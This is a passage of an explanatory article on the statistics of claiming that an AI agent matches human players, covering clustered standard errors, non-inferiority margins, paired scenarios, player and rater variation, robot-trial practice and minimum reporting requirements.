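At 73 percent success, the first part is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1600), or 1.1 percentage points. This is the naive standard error, which treats all 1,600 episodes as independent. If ρ is 0.3, the second part is √3.7, and the standard error rises to about 2.1 points. The 1,600 episodes then contain about as much information as 430 independent ones.

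The correlation of 0.3 is illustrative, because DeepMind didn't publish the actual value. Its researchers calculated their error bars across all continuations, which appears to be the naive method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports an even larger correction for one language-model test that asks several questions about each passage of text. The corrected standard error was three times the naive figure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. The naive figure in the STS example is 48 percent too small.

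Researchers with the full results can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ, by taking the standard deviation of the 160 scenarios' success rates and dividing it by √160. They can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole scenarios with replacement and measures how much the overall score varies.

*Stateful CARS* (2026) ran language-model agents on the same 15 tasks six times and counted the results as 15 units of evidence, not 90. The pooled result had a lower bound of −0.089, just inside the non-inferiority margin of 0.10. But four of the six runs failed the test when analyzed separately, and two runs of the same setup moved the score by 0.133 in opposite directions. The paper concluded that 15 tasks were too few to claim non-inferiority.

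Repeated attempts are useful for measuring reliability. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted a robot task as a success only if the agent completed it in all three attempts from the same starting state. To compare people with agents on that measure, researchers would have to give people three attempts and apply the same rule.

### An agent at 70 percent and people at 73

Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 percent of the STS and people at 73 percent, each with a standard error of 2.1 points. If we treat them as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 points. The lower bound is:

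−3 − 1.645 × 3.0 ≈ −8

The agent passes with a 10-point margin and fails with a 5-point one. An ordinary significance test would detect no difference between the agent and people (p is about 0.3), whichever margin the researchers chose.

Failing the 5-point test doesn't show that the agent is more than 5 points worse. Its measured shortfall is 3 points, and it failed because the study is too imprecise to rule out a shortfall above 5.

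### Using the same scenarios for both

The calculation above is too pessimistic if people and the agent attempted the same scenarios. A suite with many hard scenarios lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question for this reason. The standard error becomes:

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_H² − 2r × SE_A × SE_H)

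SE_A and SE_H are the standard errors for the agent and the people, and r is the correlation between their success rates across scenarios. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.0 to 2.1 points and the lower bound rises from −8 to −6.5, without extra ratings. If people and the agent tend to fail in different scenarios, r is close to zero and pairing barely helps.

The agent still fails with a 5-point margin. More attempts at the same scenarios would help less than one might expect:

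| Scenarios | Attempts at each | Episodes for each side | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 1,600 | 2.1 points |
| 160 | 100 | 16,000 | 1.7 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1.4 points |

Collecting ten times as many ratings on the same 160 scenarios reduces the error less than spreading the original number of ratings over new scenarios. Rating more attempts at the same scenarios only averages out luck within each one and can't correct for an unrepresentative set. This doesn't matter if researchers only want to describe performance on those 160 scenarios, but the claim that "the agent follows instructions as well as people do" also covers other scenarios.

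Finding 1,600 good scenarios takes more work than replaying 160, so the best design depends on which costs more, choosing scenarios or rating episodes. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference. Adapted to non-inferiority, with an 80 percent chance of passing, it is:

scenarios needed = 6.2 × V / (Δ − s)²

V is the variance of the difference between the two success rates across scenarios, about 0.073 in this example, and s is the agent's true shortfall. With ten attempts at each scenario and a 5-point margin, an agent exactly as good as people needs about 180 scenarios. An agent 3 points worse needs about 1,100, because only 2 points separate it from the margin. With a 10-point margin, that same weaker agent needs about 90. The STS is therefore large enough to support a claim of parity within 10 points, but not within 5 points unless the agent really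 is as good as people.

### What more episodes can't reduce

The human score comes from particular players, but the calculations so far have treated it as the score of people in general. Collecting more episodes from the same players only makes the estimate for those players more precise.

Suppose people's abilities on the STS have a standard deviation of 15 points, a rough estimate based on the 22-point gap between GameWorld's two students. With ten players, this adds an error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points. Even with paired scenarios, the standard error of the difference rises to 5.2 points and the lower bound falls to about −11.6, so the agent now fails with the 10-point margin too. If its measured shortfall stayed at 3 points, the agent would need about 17 players to pass.

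A small human sample can make a strict margin impossible to meet. In *SIMA 2*, the newcomers' score on 25 ASKA tasks has a standard error of over 9 points if each task counts once. If an agent got the same score, the lower bound on the difference between them would be about −15 points, even if researchers had measured the agent's success rate perfectly.

More episodes can't remove a bias that raters share. Rating errors also shrink the gap between two scores, which can make parity easier to claim. If raters mislabel 10 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, a true gap of 12 points becomes 9.6, which is inside a 10-point margin. Careless ratings can therefore help a researcher pass a non-inferiority test, although they usually make it harder to show a difference in an ordinary test. Human players who make no attempt can also make a non-inferiority test easier to pass.

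The choice of tasks also limits what the test can show. Adding thousands of scenarios in the STS's 16 categories would not show whether the agent can hold a conversation, because the setter is silent after the takeover. Researchers would have to add new categories or restrict the claim to the existing ones.

A single statistical model can account for several of these sources together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses one to separate differences between language models from differences between questions. Researchers could add terms for human players and raters in the same way, but the model can't estimate how much players vary from data on only two of them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) similarly warns that corrections for repeated measurements can be unreliable when there are few independent runs. BASALT has the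 same problem with its eleven seeds per task. TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates don't solve it, because TrueSkill treats every verdict as new evidence even if the seed or rater has appeared before.

### What robot trials add

Researchers who test robots have thought carefully about fair comparisons, partly because each trial is expensive, but their reporting is still uneven. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reports that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated how many trials a success rate was based on.

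*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes trials at Toyota Research Institute that are a useful example. The team ran 1,800 real trials. Each agent had 50 real trials and 200 simulated ones on each task under each set of conditions. For each starting arrangement, the evaluators tested all the agents in random order without knowing which was which. Before every trial, they arranged the objects to match a reference image. Other people then checked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 recorded trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 percent of them.

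Most of this transfers to rated game episodes. Raters can watch human and agent videos in random order, with names and other labels removed, and a second group can check a sample of their verdicts. Matching the starting point is easier in a game, because researchers can use the same seed or replay. Hiding who is playing is harder, because an agent's movements may reveal it. To test how well the blinding worked, researchers could ask raters afterwards to guess which players were agents.

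The robot trials compared agents with one another, so their sample sizes don't necessarily suit a claim about people. At a success rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about ±14 points with 50 trials and about ±7 with 200. *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten episodes per task, which gives about ±30 points, and recommends at least 100 for conclusions about a single task or for differences under 10 points. Even 100 would be too few to test a 5-point margin on one task.

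Some robot researchers run fewer trials by using a sequential test, which lets them check results as they arrive and stop early. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that one such test needed up to 32 percent fewer trials with the same error rates. Researchers have to choose this kind of test in advance, because if they repeatedly run an ordinary test and stop as soon as the agent passes, they will pass too many agents. A sequential test for the STS would also have to treat the ten attempts at a scenario as related.

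### The minimum to report

For a reader to check a claim that an agent matches people, the report has to state at least:

- which people and tasks the claim covers, the margin, the reason for it and when the researchers chose it
- the number of scenarios or seeds, the number of attempts at each, and whether people and the agent faced the same ones
- the number of human players, how many episodes each played and each player's score
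- the number of raters, how many judged each episode, whether they knew who was playing, and their error rates for people and agents separately
- the difference between the two scores with its lower bound, and whether the calculation allows for repeated scenarios and for variation among players
- any episodes the researchers left out, and how many versions of the agent they tried on the same test before choosing this one

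Picking the best of many versions of an agent introduces bias, which researchers can avoid by choosing the version on one set of scenarios and testing the claim on another.

A table with one row per verdict, listing the scenario, player, rater and result, would let readers recalculate the difference and try other margins. People and agents attempted the same STS suite, but DeepMind didn't publish people's results on each scenario, so outside researchers can't calculate the paired standard error.
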